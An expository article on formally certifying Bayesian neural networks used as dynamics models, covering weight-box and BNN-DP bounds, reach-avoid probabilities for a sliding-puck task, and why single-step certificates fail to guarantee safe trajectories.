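# Certifying Bayesian neural networks: from single predictions to whole trajectories

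## Bayesian neural networks as models of a controlled system

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights are random variables with a probability distribution learned from data. For any input it gives a distribution of outputs rather than a single output, and the spread reflects how uncertain the output remains given the data. Control engineers use neural networks to model systems whose equations they do not know. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes such models as increasingly common in robotics, where writing down the equations is often infeasible. Bayesian neural networks appeal to people concerned about how a controller behaves when its model is wrong.

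Most methods for certifying a Bayesian neural network prove a statement about a single prediction, namely that for every input in some set, the output very probably stays in a safe range. When the network models a controlled system, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the certificate must address whether the whole trajectory avoids unsafe states and reaches its goal.

In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) give the usual reasons for using a Bayesian model of a controlled system. A slight bias in a learned model can spoil a controller trained on it, and an overconfident model can lead to unsafe exploration early in learning. Gaussian processes, an older family of probabilistic models, tend to have better calibrated uncertainty but cope badly with many dimensions and large datasets. Bayesian neural networks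 offer some of that calibration and some ability to handle larger problems, but the calculations they require can't be done exactly.

### Weights, prior and posterior

A neural network is a function $f^w$ computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each resulting number. The long list $w$ contains all the adjustable weights and biases, together called "weights" from here on. Changing $w$ makes the same architecture compute a different function.

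Ordinary training searches for one $w$ that fits the data well and discards the others. But many weight vectors may fit the data about equally well and still disagree badly on inputs far from it, and a single trained network doesn't reveal this disagreement. It can even become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) recounts a result that, for classifiers with ReLU activations, confidence in the answer grows without limit as a training input is scaled up.

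The Bayesian approach keeps all the weight vectors and gives each a degree of plausibility. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the dataset $D$ if $w$ were the right weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after training:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

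The numerator is easy to compute for any given $w$, since it only requires running the network on the data and multiplying two numbers. Exact inference fails because the denominator, known as the evidence, adds up the numerator over every possible weight vector. Even a network with six inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and four outputs, which is tiny by current standards, has 554 weights, so a grid with ten values per weight would have $10^{554}$ points. The activations also make the integrand too complicated for a closed formula. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) add in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that the posterior of such a network is high-dimensional and highly non-convex, so even sampling from it is hard.

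In practice, then, "the posterior" means an approximation of the posterior, and any certificate holds for that approximation. Two kinds matter for what follows.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a set of weight samples. It treats the current weight vector as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the plausible weights, gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a number of steps, and then accepts or rejects its new position. The acceptance rule compares the numerator of Bayes' rule at the old and new positions, so the evidence cancels. Arbel and colleagues explain that such sampling is asymptotically exact, meaning that the samples follow the true posterior if the sampler runs long enough, but that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions.

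Variational inference replaces the posterior by a simpler distribution $q(w)$, usually a Gaussian, and adjusts its means and variances to bring it as close to the posterior as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising this divergence does not require the evidence either. The method is much faster than sampling and yields a formula for the distribution, which makes it easier to compute how much probability lies in a region of weight space. However, a Gaussian cannot represent multiple peaks, which the posterior may have, and variational inference also tends to understate the uncertainty.

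### What the network predicts, and two reasons to be unsure

Given a posterior, the prediction for an input $x$ is the average of what all the weight vectors predict, weighted by their plausibility. This is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

This integral has no closed form either. The usual approximation is to draw weight vectors from the posterior, run each resulting network on $x$, and look at the collection of outputs.

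That collection spreads out for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the weights. It arises because the data do not determine which network is right, and more data would reduce it. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the system itself. The same state and action lead to slightly different results on different occasions, and would even if we knew the right weights. In the formula, $p(w \mid D)$ represents the epistemic uncertainty and $p(y \mid x, w)$ represents the aleatoric uncertainty.

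An invented example shows why uncertainty about the network should be kept separate from noise in the system. The output is a speed. Half of the posterior belongs to networks that predict 0.30 and half to networks that predict 0.40, and the system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The predictive distribution therefore has two narrow peaks with almost nothing between them. If speeds below 0.36 are safe, the probability of safety is one half, because safety is almost certain under the first group of networks and almost impossible under the second. Replacing the posterior with its average prediction, 0.35, and keeping the noise raises that probability to about 0.84, although no network in the posterior predicts 0.35. The predictive distribution has a variance of 0.0026, of which 0.0025 comes from disagreement between the networks, and only that part would shrink with more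 data.

### The closed loop

To use a Bayesian neural network as a dynamics model is to let it predict the next state of a system from the present state and the action taken. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the resulting system as

$$x_k = f^{w}(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

The symbols mean the following.

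- $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$: a list of $n$ numbers that describes the system at that moment.
- $u_{k-1}$ is the action taken at the previous step, for instance a force.
- $f^{w}$ is the neural network, with weights $w$ that follow the posterior.
- $v_k$ is the noise. It has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, at every step.
- $\pi_k$ is the policy, the rule that maps the present state to an action. It involves no chance, but it may differ from step to step, so that the controller can act differently when little time is left.

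The loop runs like this. The policy looks up the action for $x_0$, the model turns state and action into a distribution for $x_1$, the policy responds to whatever $x_1$ turns out to be, and so on. This is a closed loop because each resulting state goes back into the policy. It is also iterated prediction, because each predicted state goes back into the same model. (The equation leaves open whether one weight vector serves for the whole run or each step draws a new one, and the answer can change the probabilities.)

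The Bayesian neural network can also be the policy instead of the model of the system. Wicker and colleagues describe 2021 work by Mathias Lechner and colleagues that uses this arrangement with known, deterministic dynamics. The uncertain weights make the action random, but the system's response to any given action is fully predictable. A certificate for one arrangement does not carry over to the other, so evaluating a "certified Bayesian controller" requires first knowing whether the policy or the dynamics model is Bayesian.

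### A puck and an obstacle

A small task from Wicker and colleagues illustrates the loop. A puck slides on a plane. Its state has four coordinates, two for position and two for velocity, and the action is a force with two components, each between −1 and 1. An obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal, so the puck has to go around it.

With the constants they use (mass 5, friction 1, a time step of 0.35), one step changes the position $p$ and the velocity $s$ along each axis as follows:

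$$p' = p + 0.35\,s, \qquad s' = 0.93\,s + 0.07\,u.$$

(The paper prints the left-hand side as a time derivative, but the matrices make sense only as a one-step update.) The difficulty comes from the coefficient 0.07, which makes the force weak compared with the momentum. A puck moving at speed 0.5 takes six steps to stop under full braking and travels about 0.55 in that time. So the puck can be in a safe position, well clear of the obstacle, and already be certain to hit it.

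The learner is given the positions of the goal and the obstacles, but not these equations. It learns from observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Wicker and colleagues collected at most 7,500 transitions, in 15 rounds of up to 20 runs with at most 25 steps each. The first transitions came from random states and actions, and the later ones from running the current policy. The model is the 554-weight network counted above, with 500 samples of its weights drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Since most of the data come from places the policy tends to visit, the model's predictions should be more uncertain elsewhere. The model includes the Gaussian noise term $v_k$, although the true equations contain no noise.

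### The probability of arriving safely

A trajectory is a sequence of states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the number of steps $N$ is the horizon. The goal set $G$ contains the states that count as arrival. The safe set $S$ contains the states that the puck may pass through on the way; for the puck that means positions off the obstacle and within bounds. The two sets do not overlap. For a starting state $x_0$ and a policy $\pi$, the reach-avoid probability is

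$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0) = \Pr\left[\,\text{for some } k \le N:\; x_k \in G \text{ and } x_j \in S \text{ for all } j < k\,\right].$$

Under this definition, a puck that clips the obstacle fails even if it then reaches the goal, and so does one that circles safely until time runs out. A puck that reaches the goal without hitting the obstacle succeeds, even if it then shoots out the far side. The definition depends on the state only at whole time steps. At speed 0.5 the puck moves 0.175 per step, so it could cut across a thin corner of an obstacle between steps without this counting as a failure.

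For systems without randomness, researchers can require more than a probability. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies ordinary neural network controllers, defines the reach property as all trajectories getting to the goal, and the avoid property as all trajectories missing the unsafe states at every step. With Gaussian noise, no policy could satisfy the avoid property if there is an obstacle anywhere on the plane. A Gaussian has no largest value, so every step has some chance, however small, of landing on the obstacle, and researchers can guarantee only a probability of avoiding it.

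We are given a trained Bayesian neural network, a policy for the puck, the goal set $G$, the safe set $S$, a horizon, and a region of starting states. The task is to find as large a number $p$ as possible and prove that, from every starting state in the region, the puck has probability at least $p$ of reaching $G$ within the horizon without first leaving $S$. Setting $p = 0$ always works but is useless, so the effort goes into raising $p$ while keeping the proof valid.

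### Why simulation does not do the job

A shortcut is to estimate the reach-avoid probability by simulation, which means drawing weights and noise, running the loop for $N$ steps, repeating this a hundred times, and counting the successes. The estimate is usually decent, but it can be higher than the true value. Even if all hundred runs succeed, the true probability of failure could still be close to 3%, at the 95% confidence level. More runs reduce this margin but never eliminate it.

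An engineer can turn the count into a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, which is good enough for many purposes. However, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that guarantees from simulated runs bound the rate of violations over a distribution of trajectories and need not account for the worst case. A region contains infinitely many starting states, and a hundred runs test at most a hundred of them, so a policy could fail from a small set of states that the simulation never tried. A proven lower bound holds for every state in the region.

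Proven bounds tend to be lower than the success rates seen in simulation, sometimes much lower. Wicker and colleagues compared the two in a 2021 paper, for starting states near the goal and with simulations of 100 runs. For the puck, on an easier course without an obstacle, the simulated success rate was 0.738 and the average proven bound was 0.444. For a hovercraft on the same course the figures were 1.00 and 0.668, and for a simple car on a zigzag course they were 1.00 and 0.786. Nearly all of the difference arises because the method of proof is conservative. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since a hundred runs with a success rate near 0.74 have a standard error of about 0.04.

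An obstacle can make the bound too conservative to be useful. In the same paper, the bound for the region directly behind the obstacle was 0, although simulated pucks got round it and reached the goal. A bound of 0.444 means that the probability under the learned model is at least 0.444, and it may well be much higher. A bound of 0 gives no information, so it does not imply that the puck will crash.

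## Certifying a single prediction

A one-step certificate is a proven statement about a single prediction. It covers every input in a set $T$ and refers to a set $S$ of safe outputs. For the puck, $T$ could be a small region of positions and velocities together with a range of forces, and $S$ a rectangle of next states clear of the obstacle.

Most experiments with such certificates use image classifiers rather than dynamics models, but the mathematics is the same. For a classifier, $T$ contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ in each pixel, and $S$ contains the outputs that leave the label unchanged.

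### Two meanings of a safe prediction

Probabilistic robustness is the probability of drawing a weight vector whose network sends every input in $T$ into $S$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\left[\, f^w(x) \in S \text{ for all } x \in T \,\right].$$

This is the posterior mass of the networks that are safe on every input in $T$. A lower bound on it is a uniform certificate, because the same weight vector must be safe on all of $T$. A pointwise certificate considers each input separately and can be higher. This difference matters more when predictions follow one another in time.

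Decision robustness concerns the prediction after averaging over the posterior. In regression with squared error, the best single answer is the mean output $\mathbb{E}_w[f^w(x)]$, and in classification it is the class with the highest average probability. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) calls a network decision-robust if this answer lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $T$. The paper proves this by computing lower and upper bounds on the average that hold over all of $T$.

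The property to certify depends on how the system uses the posterior. Probabilistic robustness suits a designer who draws one network and uses it, or who wants to know how much of the posterior meets a specification. If the software averages the outputs and acts on the average, decision robustness is more suitable. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) prefer to certify the averaged prediction because that is how people normally run these networks.

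For a dynamics model, the average can be misleading. In the earlier example with two groups of networks, the mean speed of 0.35 is within the safe range, so the model is decision-robust, but its probabilistic robustness is only one half. Both properties cover only the network's output $f^w(x)$, not the Gaussian noise $v_k$, so anyone certifying the next state of a noisy system has to account for the noise separately.

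Computing $P_{\text{safe}}$ exactly is infeasible. Even with one fixed weight vector, deciding whether all inputs in $T$ are safe is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take time exponential in the size of the network. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates the probability from samples, with a stated confidence. The methods below instead produce bounds that hold with certainty for the given posterior.

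### Weight boxes

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that searches the posterior for regions in which every network is safe.

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Widen it into a weight box, with one interval for each weight. The intervals are centred on the draw and are wider for weights with more spread.
3. Compute intervals that contain every output that any network in the box can produce from any input in $T$.
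4. Keep the box if all these outputs lie in $S$, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat many times, then add up the posterior mass of the kept boxes, provided that they do not overlap.

Every weight vector in a kept box is safe, so the total is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. Weights outside the kept boxes contribute nothing, even if they are safe and the search simply missed them. Boxes are a convenient shape because, when the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and deviations $\sigma_j$, the mass of a box with intervals $[l_j, u_j]$ is a product:

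$$P(\text{box}) = \prod_j \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A network with one weight, $y = wx$, illustrates the method. The input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the weight $w$ has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1.3. If any input gives an unsafe output, the largest one does, so a weight is safe exactly when $1.1w \le 1.3$, or $w \le 1.182$. The true value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore $\Phi(1.818) \approx 0.965$.

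Suppose the algorithm tries the box $[0.9, 1.1]$. The largest output is $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$, which is safe, so the algorithm keeps the box and has a proven bound of 0.683. The box $[0.7, 1.18]$ is also safe, with a largest output of 1.298, and raises the bound to 0.963. The test accepts or rejects a box as a whole, so it would reject all of a slightly wider box that reached 1.19.

We get an upper bound the same way, by collecting boxes in which every network is unsafe. We can show that a box is unsafe by finding one input for which all its networks give outputs outside $S$. For the input 1.1, every weight in $[1.19, 1.40]$ gives an output of at least 1.309. This box holds 0.029 of the mass, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.971. Combined with the lower bound, this puts $P_{\text{safe}}$ between 0.963 and 0.971.

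### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation computes a network's output interval one layer at a time. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, and both the inputs and the weights lie in known intervals. The smallest and largest possible products occur at the ends of those intervals, so for each input and its weight, the algorithm computes the four products of the endpoints and keeps the lowest and highest. It adds the lowest products and the lower end of the bias to get the lower end of the neuron's sum, and adds the highest products and the upper end of the bias to get the upper end. The usual activations never decrease as their input grows, so applying the activation to both ends gives the interval that goes into the next layer.

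The resulting interval is always wide enough, but it can be far too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose two hidden neurons both pass on the input $x$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows the two neurons to have different values of $x$ and returns $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

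Linear bound propagation reduces this loss. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input and the weights instead of constants, so in the example the two copies of $x$ cancel. The tighter bounds take longer to compute. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance with 512 hidden units, Wicker and colleagues tested 10,500 boxes in 136 seconds with intervals and 723 seconds with linear bounds.

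### Counting overlapping boxes

Random draws cluster where the posterior is dense, so the boxes around them often overlap. In the one-weight example, the boxes $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $[0.95, 1.15]$ are both safe and hold 0.683 and 0.625 of the mass. These masses add up to 1.31, which cannot be a probability. The union of the boxes is $[0.9, 1.15]$, which holds 0.775 of the mass.

With one weight we can simply merge the intervals. With several weights the union of two overlapping boxes is usually not a box, and the smallest box around both contains weight vectors that nobody has checked. A sound alternative is to add up the masses and subtract the mass of every pairwise overlap. Each overlap is itself a box, so its mass is easy to compute, and the result never exceeds the mass of the union. (It can be negative when many boxes overlap in the same place, which is safe but useless.)

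The code published with the 2020 paper did this bookkeeping incorrectly. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) found that the code merged the intervals separately for each weight, computed the probability of each merged interval, and multiplied these probabilities together. The product includes combinations of intervals that don't belong to any safe box.

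Suppose a network has two weights, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and the safe boxes are the one where both weights lie in $[-1, 0]$ and the one where both lie in $[0, 1]$. Each box holds 0.117 of the mass, so the correct total is 0.233. Merging the intervals first gives $[-1, 1]$ for each weight and a total of $0.683^2 = 0.466$. Half of that mass comes from pairs with one weight above its mean and the other below, which the algorithm never tested. With $n$ weights, the same mistake inflates the bound by a factor of $2^{n-1}$.

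Without hinting at an error, Batten and colleagues asked two other experts to look at the code, and both found the same one. The 2020 paper's method is correct, but its published probabilities are too high. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the paper gives a bound within 5% of a sampling estimate. With the corrected code, Batten and colleagues obtained a mean bound of 22%. Anyone who reuses the original code or compares a new method with the 2020 figures needs to correct them first.

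### What happens with many weights

The mass of a box has one factor for every weight, and this makes boxes weak in large networks. An interval of two deviations on each side holds about 95.4% of the mass of one Gaussian weight. For 1,000 independent weights, the corresponding box holds

$$0.9545^{1000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-21}$$

of the mass. Adding more boxes does not rescue the bound, because it would take exponentially many of them.

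Modestly widening a box lets it hold much more of the posterior mass, but the box then also contains corners where all the weights take extreme values together. With 3.4 standard deviations on each side, a box holds half the mass for 1,000 weights, and even a million weights need just under 5. For example, suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by an independent weight with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, but within a box of 3.4 deviations it can move by 3.4 in either direction, which is 34 times its own deviation. Essentially no draw from the posterior reaches these extremes, but the algorithm must still reject the box if the network is unsafe there. Interval arithmetic then loosens the bounds further at every layer.

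Batten and colleagues therefore start with a small box around each draw and enlarge it step by step until the safety test fails, then keep the last box that passed. A refined version uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that move the output away from the unsafe region. The box $[0.7, 1.18]$ in the one-weight example is lopsided in this way. It reaches three standard deviations down, where smaller weights only make the output safer, and 1.8 standard deviations up. The symmetric box with the same upper end gives a bound of only 0.928.

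They compared the three procedures on MNIST classifiers, giving each procedure the same number of bound computations per image. The last three columns give the mean lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, in percent.

| Hidden layers × units | $\epsilon$ | Fixed-size boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
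| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 × 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 × 150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |

Growing the boxes helps a lot with one hidden layer and much less with two. The largest gain is 32 percentage points, for the smallest one-layer network, although the abstract reports bounds "up to 40% tighter". The result for the largest network is hard to interpret because that network classifies only 68% of the images correctly to begin with.

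The first six networks come from the 2020 paper, and their weights have standard deviations of only about 0.00001, which is why boxes can work with so many weights. The smallest of the six has about 100,000 weights, so a box must extend 4.5 standard deviations on each side to hold half the probability mass, but that changes each weight by less than 0.00005. These networks barely differ from ordinary ones with fixed weights. The last two have standard deviations of about 0.001, which makes them a more serious test, but they are smaller than the other networks with two hidden layers.

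For the network with one layer of 256 units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. Few images therefore had a bound near the mean of 51.2%, which is roughly the share of the images that the method could certify.

Batten and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Only the network's last three layers were Bayesian. The mean bound rose from 22.0% to 35.6%. But the paper lists $\epsilon = 0$ for this experiment, which would mean that each certificate covers one unaltered image and only the weights are uncertain.

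### Bounding the averaged prediction

Weight boxes can also bound the average output. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues take disjoint boxes and find, for each box, the lowest output that any network in it can give for any input in $T$. They weight each minimum by the mass of its box and add the results, assuming the worst possible output for the mass outside the boxes. If the boxes hold 90% of the mass and the probability of the correct class is at least 0.8 in all of them, the average probability is at least $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.72$, since the worst possible probability is 0.

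An upper bound can also certify that a classifier is uncertain. In one example, a classifier for two kinds of traffic sign is given a 50 km/h sign, and its average probability for the correct class stays above 0.81 for every image within $\epsilon = 2/255$ of the original. For a nonsense sign, the upper bounds for both classes stay below a threshold of 0.75, so no image in the set around that sign can make the network confident in either label.

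The formula uses the worst possible output, which limits its use in regression. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but a regression output such as the predicted velocity of a puck is unbounded. Under a Gaussian posterior, the weights outside the boxes can produce arbitrarily large outputs, so the bound is infinite however little probability mass those weights hold. Truncating the posterior is one way to avoid this.

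Berrada and colleagues take this route, but replace the boxes with an optimisation over layers. An exact bound would require tracking the full distribution of values from each layer to the next. Their method, the functional Lagrangian, drops the requirement that consecutive layers match exactly and instead penalises any mismatch, using a function of the values in each layer. The problem then splits into separate maximisations, one for each layer, and their total is a valid upper bound for any choice of penalty functions. A computer can therefore adjust these functions to lower the bound while keeping it valid. The best possible penalty functions make the bound exact, but in their experiments on Bayesian networks they use linear ones to keep the maximisations easy.

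They tested the method on 500 images with the same MNIST networks from 2020. For one hidden layer of 512 units and $\epsilon = 0.025$, it certified the averaged classification of 74.6% of the images, compared with 60.2% for linear bound propagation. For two layers of 1,024 units and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the figures were 42.4% and 39.4%. Computing time rose from about 17 seconds to almost nine minutes. These percentages cannot be compared with those in the table above, which are for whole networks drawn from the posterior rather than for the averaged prediction.

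Berrada and colleagues truncate the distribution of each weight at three standard deviations, which removes only 0.27% of its mass. With 100,000 independent weights, though, the probability that a draw from the original distribution has every weight within that limit is below $10^{-115}$. The certificate therefore covers only the truncated network, even though its average predictions may be nearly the same as the original's.

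### BNN-DP

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, bound the averaged prediction without truncating the posterior. They treat the layers of a network as the time steps of a random process and work backward from the output, a technique known as dynamic programming. For each layer $k$ they define a function $V_k(z)$, the average final output given that the layer has the values $z$. If $W_k$ holds the random weights and biases leading out of layer $k$, $\phi_k$ is the activation, and $K$ is the last hidden layer, then for regression

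$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[W_K (z,1)^{\top}\right], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_k\!\left(\phi_k\!\left(W_{k-1}(z,1)^{\top}\right)\right)\right].$$

The 1 appended to $z$ multiplies the biases. After the last backward step, $V_0(x)$ is the averaged prediction for the input $x$. The functions $V_k$ are also the best possible price functions in the method of Berrada and colleagues, so the two methods are different ways of looking for the same functions. For classification, the first formula also includes the step that turns outputs into class probabilities.

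A small example shows why this avoids the trouble with boxes. The hidden value is $h = \max(0, w_1 x)$, the output is $w_2 h$, and $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 as before. The weight $w_1$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and $w_2$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Working backward from the output, we get $V_1(h) = 2h$, because only the mean of $w_2$ affects the average. Then $V_0(x) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0, w_1 x)]$, which equals $2x$ to many decimal places because $w_1$ is almost never negative. So the averaged prediction lies between 1.8 and 2.2.

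A single weight box that extends three standard deviations on each side allows any output between 0.315 and 5.005. Dividing the box into many smaller ones could narrow that range, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of weights. BNN-DP averages over the weights of one layer at a time and doesn't need to divide the weight space.

In a larger network the functions $V_k$ are too complicated to write down, so BNN-DP encloses them between piecewise linear functions. Linear pieces are useful because the average of a linear function depends only on the average of its input. For fixed values $z$ in one layer, each neuron in the next layer receives a Gaussian sum whose mean and variance follow directly from $z$, so its average activation is easy to compute. This average is a curved function of $z$, so the algorithm encloses it between linear pieces again and moves back another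 layer. The algorithm needs several pieces because Gaussian weights make the range of hidden values unlimited, and a single line bounds a curve poorly over such a range.

Adams and colleagues report that their certified lower bounds on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, were 93% better on average than those of Berrada and colleagues, and about a thousand times faster to compute. The method assumes that weights in different layers are independent. Most forms of variational inference also assume this, but a posterior with correlations between layers would again require dividing up weight space.

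For a controlled system, the main limitation of BNN-DP is that it bounds the average output. In the two-weight example, it proves that this average is at most 2.2, although individual networks often predict more than 2.5. A dynamics model needs a bound on how often the next state leaves $S$, and a bound on the average does not provide one.

### Posteriors made of samples, and work since 2024

The posterior for the puck's model is instead a set of 500 weight vectors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the boxes can have zero width, as Wicker and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. Each sample is an ordinary network with fixed weights and 1/500 of the mass. If a verifier proves that 430 of the 500 networks are safe for every input in $T$, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.86, and the bound no longer shrinks as the number of weights grows. The certificate covers only these 500 networks,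 and another run of the sampler would produce a different 500 and possibly a different bound.

This makes progress on ordinary networks directly useful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between verifiers for such networks, last held in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a case into smaller ones when the bounds cannot settle it, then tries again. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas networks run with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the edge of $S$ can depend on the software.

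The methods designed specifically for Bayesian neural networks date from 2020 to 2024, and newer work on random networks does not necessarily transfer to them. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) covers variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a distribution over a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from a random draw. It reduces training them for certification to the same task for deterministic networks, but the reduction relies on the randomness entering through that short list, whereas in a Bayesian neural network it enters through every weight.

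## Why one-step certificates do not add up to a guarantee over time

The methods above certify one prediction for a set of inputs that the engineer has chosen. Two groups of researchers pointed out in 2021 that this leaves out the closed loop. In their paper on iterated predictions, Wicker and colleagues write that earlier methods for Bayesian models "can only reason about static properties", meaning the output for a given input, whereas a controlled system requires statements about trajectories. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues similarly write that methods that study a network in isolation "are unable to reason holistically about the safety of the system" around it.

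Repeating a one-step certificate $N$ times does not give a trajectory guarantee. This approach has several problems, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

### Safe steps and safe trajectories

A dynamics model, unlike an image classifier, has to respond to small changes in its input. A model that predicted the same next state for every state and action would be perfectly robust in the sense used for classifiers, but it would be useless for control.

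The engineer can instead require the next state to be clear of the obstacle, but this still checks only one step. Suppose the puck is moving at speed 0.5 straight towards a wide obstacle 0.4 away. Under full braking it travels 0.175 in the first step, 0.138 in the second and 0.104 in the third, a total of 0.417. The puck meets the requirement in the first two steps and hits the obstacle in the third.

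Two certificates can be chained only if the second covers every state that the first allows as an output. The first certificate leads into $S$, the set of all states clear of the obstacle. From some of these states, the puck will hit the obstacle on the next step whatever the policy does. So no certificate can lead from all of $S$ back into $S$, however good the verifier is.

The system must also reach its goal, and checking that each next state is safe does not ensure this. A puck that stays at rest far from the obstacle passes every such check but never reaches the goal.

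### The next input is random

For the first step, the engineer can choose $T$ to be the starting region. But the model's first prediction is a distribution, so the second step starts from a random state. Wicker and colleagues (2023) explain that iterated prediction means repeatedly evaluating the network on a distribution that has no formula. Safety guarantees for iterated predictions already existed for Gaussian processes, but they don't carry over to Bayesian neural networks, whose predictive distributions are generally not Gaussian even after one step.

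One shortcut is to feed only the mean prediction into the next step. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The mean of $x$ is 0, so the prediction at the mean is $f(0) = 0$, but the mean prediction is $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$. The gap widens with more steps. Feeding back the mean gives 0 at every step, while the true mean is $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 3$ after two steps and $\mathbb{E}[x^8] = 105$ after three.

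Certificates for the averaged prediction have the same problem, because the next step starts from an actual state, which may be far from the average.

The distribution is also usually unbounded. Gaussian noise can move the state anywhere, and Lechner and colleagues point out that Gaussian weights alone typically do the same. So any bounded set $T$ chosen for the second step misses some of the possible states. The engineer has to pick a set that is likely to contain the state, bound the probability that the state lands outside it, and account for that probability at every step. How the probabilities combine depends on whether the whole trajectory uses the same weights.

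### Enclosing sets grow

If the weights are fixed and there is no noise, the output set of one step can in principle serve as the input set of the next. Every trajectory succeeds if one of these sets lies inside $G$ and all the earlier ones lie inside $S$. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) uses such sets to verify a five-step run of an ordinary neural network controller. The goal is a rectangle, and the unsafe states are those whose first coordinate is at least 0.35.

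The exact output set is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier encloses it in a simple shape, often an axis-aligned box. The box includes corners that no trajectory visits, and the next step treats these corners as reachable states.

Consider a system that rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step, and start with the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$. After one step the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of $\sqrt{2}$. The second step rotates this box, and the new enclosure has a half-width of 2. After ten steps the half-width is

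$$(\sqrt{2})^{10} = 32,$$

although the true set is the original square again.

Researchers call this the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes how the computed set can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the exact set stays small. This can happen even in a stable system. If each step in the example also shrinks the plane to 0.8 of its size, the true square has a half-width of 0.11 after ten steps, while the box has a half-width of 3.4.

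Keeping track of the set's orientation fixes the rotation example, but a single simple shape can also fit badly when the set bends. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) discusses an example in which a line segment of length 2 turns into an arc of a parabola. Any convex set that contains this arc must contain a point about 0.6 away from it, even if the verifier computes the motion exactly. Many small boxes can follow the curve more closely, but the number needed rises quickly as the tolerance shrinks. Zhang and Yap needed 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

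If an oversized box touches the obstacle, the proof of the trajectory guarantee fails, even if every possible trajectory stays well clear of the obstacle.

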